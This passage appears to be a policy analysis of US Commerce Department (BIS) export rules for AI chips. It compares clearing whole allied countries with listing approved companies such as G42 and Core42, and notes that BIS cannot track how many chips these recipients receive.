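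G42 and Core42 have only temporary approval. In its introduction to the rule, BIS said that they would have to apply to keep their status if they did not become US companies by 6 April 2027. Covington takes this to mean that their approval continues if they do become US companies. The regulation is stricter. It ends their approval on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and it does not mention becoming a US company. The two companies would be unwise to rely on making that change without also getting the notice.

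BIS expected about 50 fewer license applications a year across all the goods affected by the rule, saving only 25 hours and $950. A company building a data center benefits mainly from no longer having to wait for a license before each purchase.

### Clearing companies or clearing countries

Clearing a whole country is faster for new buyers. Under AIA, a German start-up could have received chips as soon as it signed the certification, and current rules do not require one. A similar start-up in Abu Dhabi has to wait up to 35 days for an answer and then for BIS to amend the list. Once listed, it can receive any number of shipments without a certification or notice for each one.

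Naming recipients would also be hard to extend to all 18 allies. A server maker with 200 allied customers would need 200 decisions by the Secretary of Commerce before it could supply them all. The method is better suited to the UAE, where a few large companies are likely to buy most of the chips.

A list of companies gives officials far more discretion than a list of countries with published conditions. The Federal Register gives no specific criteria for approving a company to receive chips. BIS said only that it would judge requests to use STA by US national security and foreign policy interests, including the company's record of compliance. The original list included OpenAI and X.AI but not Anthropic, a US competitor, and BIS did not explain how it chose the eight US companies. BIS did not fully explain its choice of AIA countries either, but once it had chosen Germany, every company that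 met the published conditions could use the exception.

That discretion lets BIS give each company different terms, as it did with the expiry date for G42 and Core42, and remove one company without cutting off a whole allied country. BIS can also refuse an obscure trading company that appears shortly before a large order, whereas AIA relied on the buyer's word. A list offers less protection if employees of an approved company divert the chips.

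BIS cannot tell from either method how many chips arrive. The AIA certification did not have to include the quantity. In the UAE, BIS knows who may receive chips, but the July rule does not require the recipients to report how many they have or where they keep them. BIS left the address column blank for G42 and Core42, though it had included the column to help exporters identify the companies. One of the listed companies could receive 100,000 H100s directly from Taiwan without a US export filing. BIS already collects quarterly sales figures from some foundries, so it could reasonably ask ten listed companies for similar totals.
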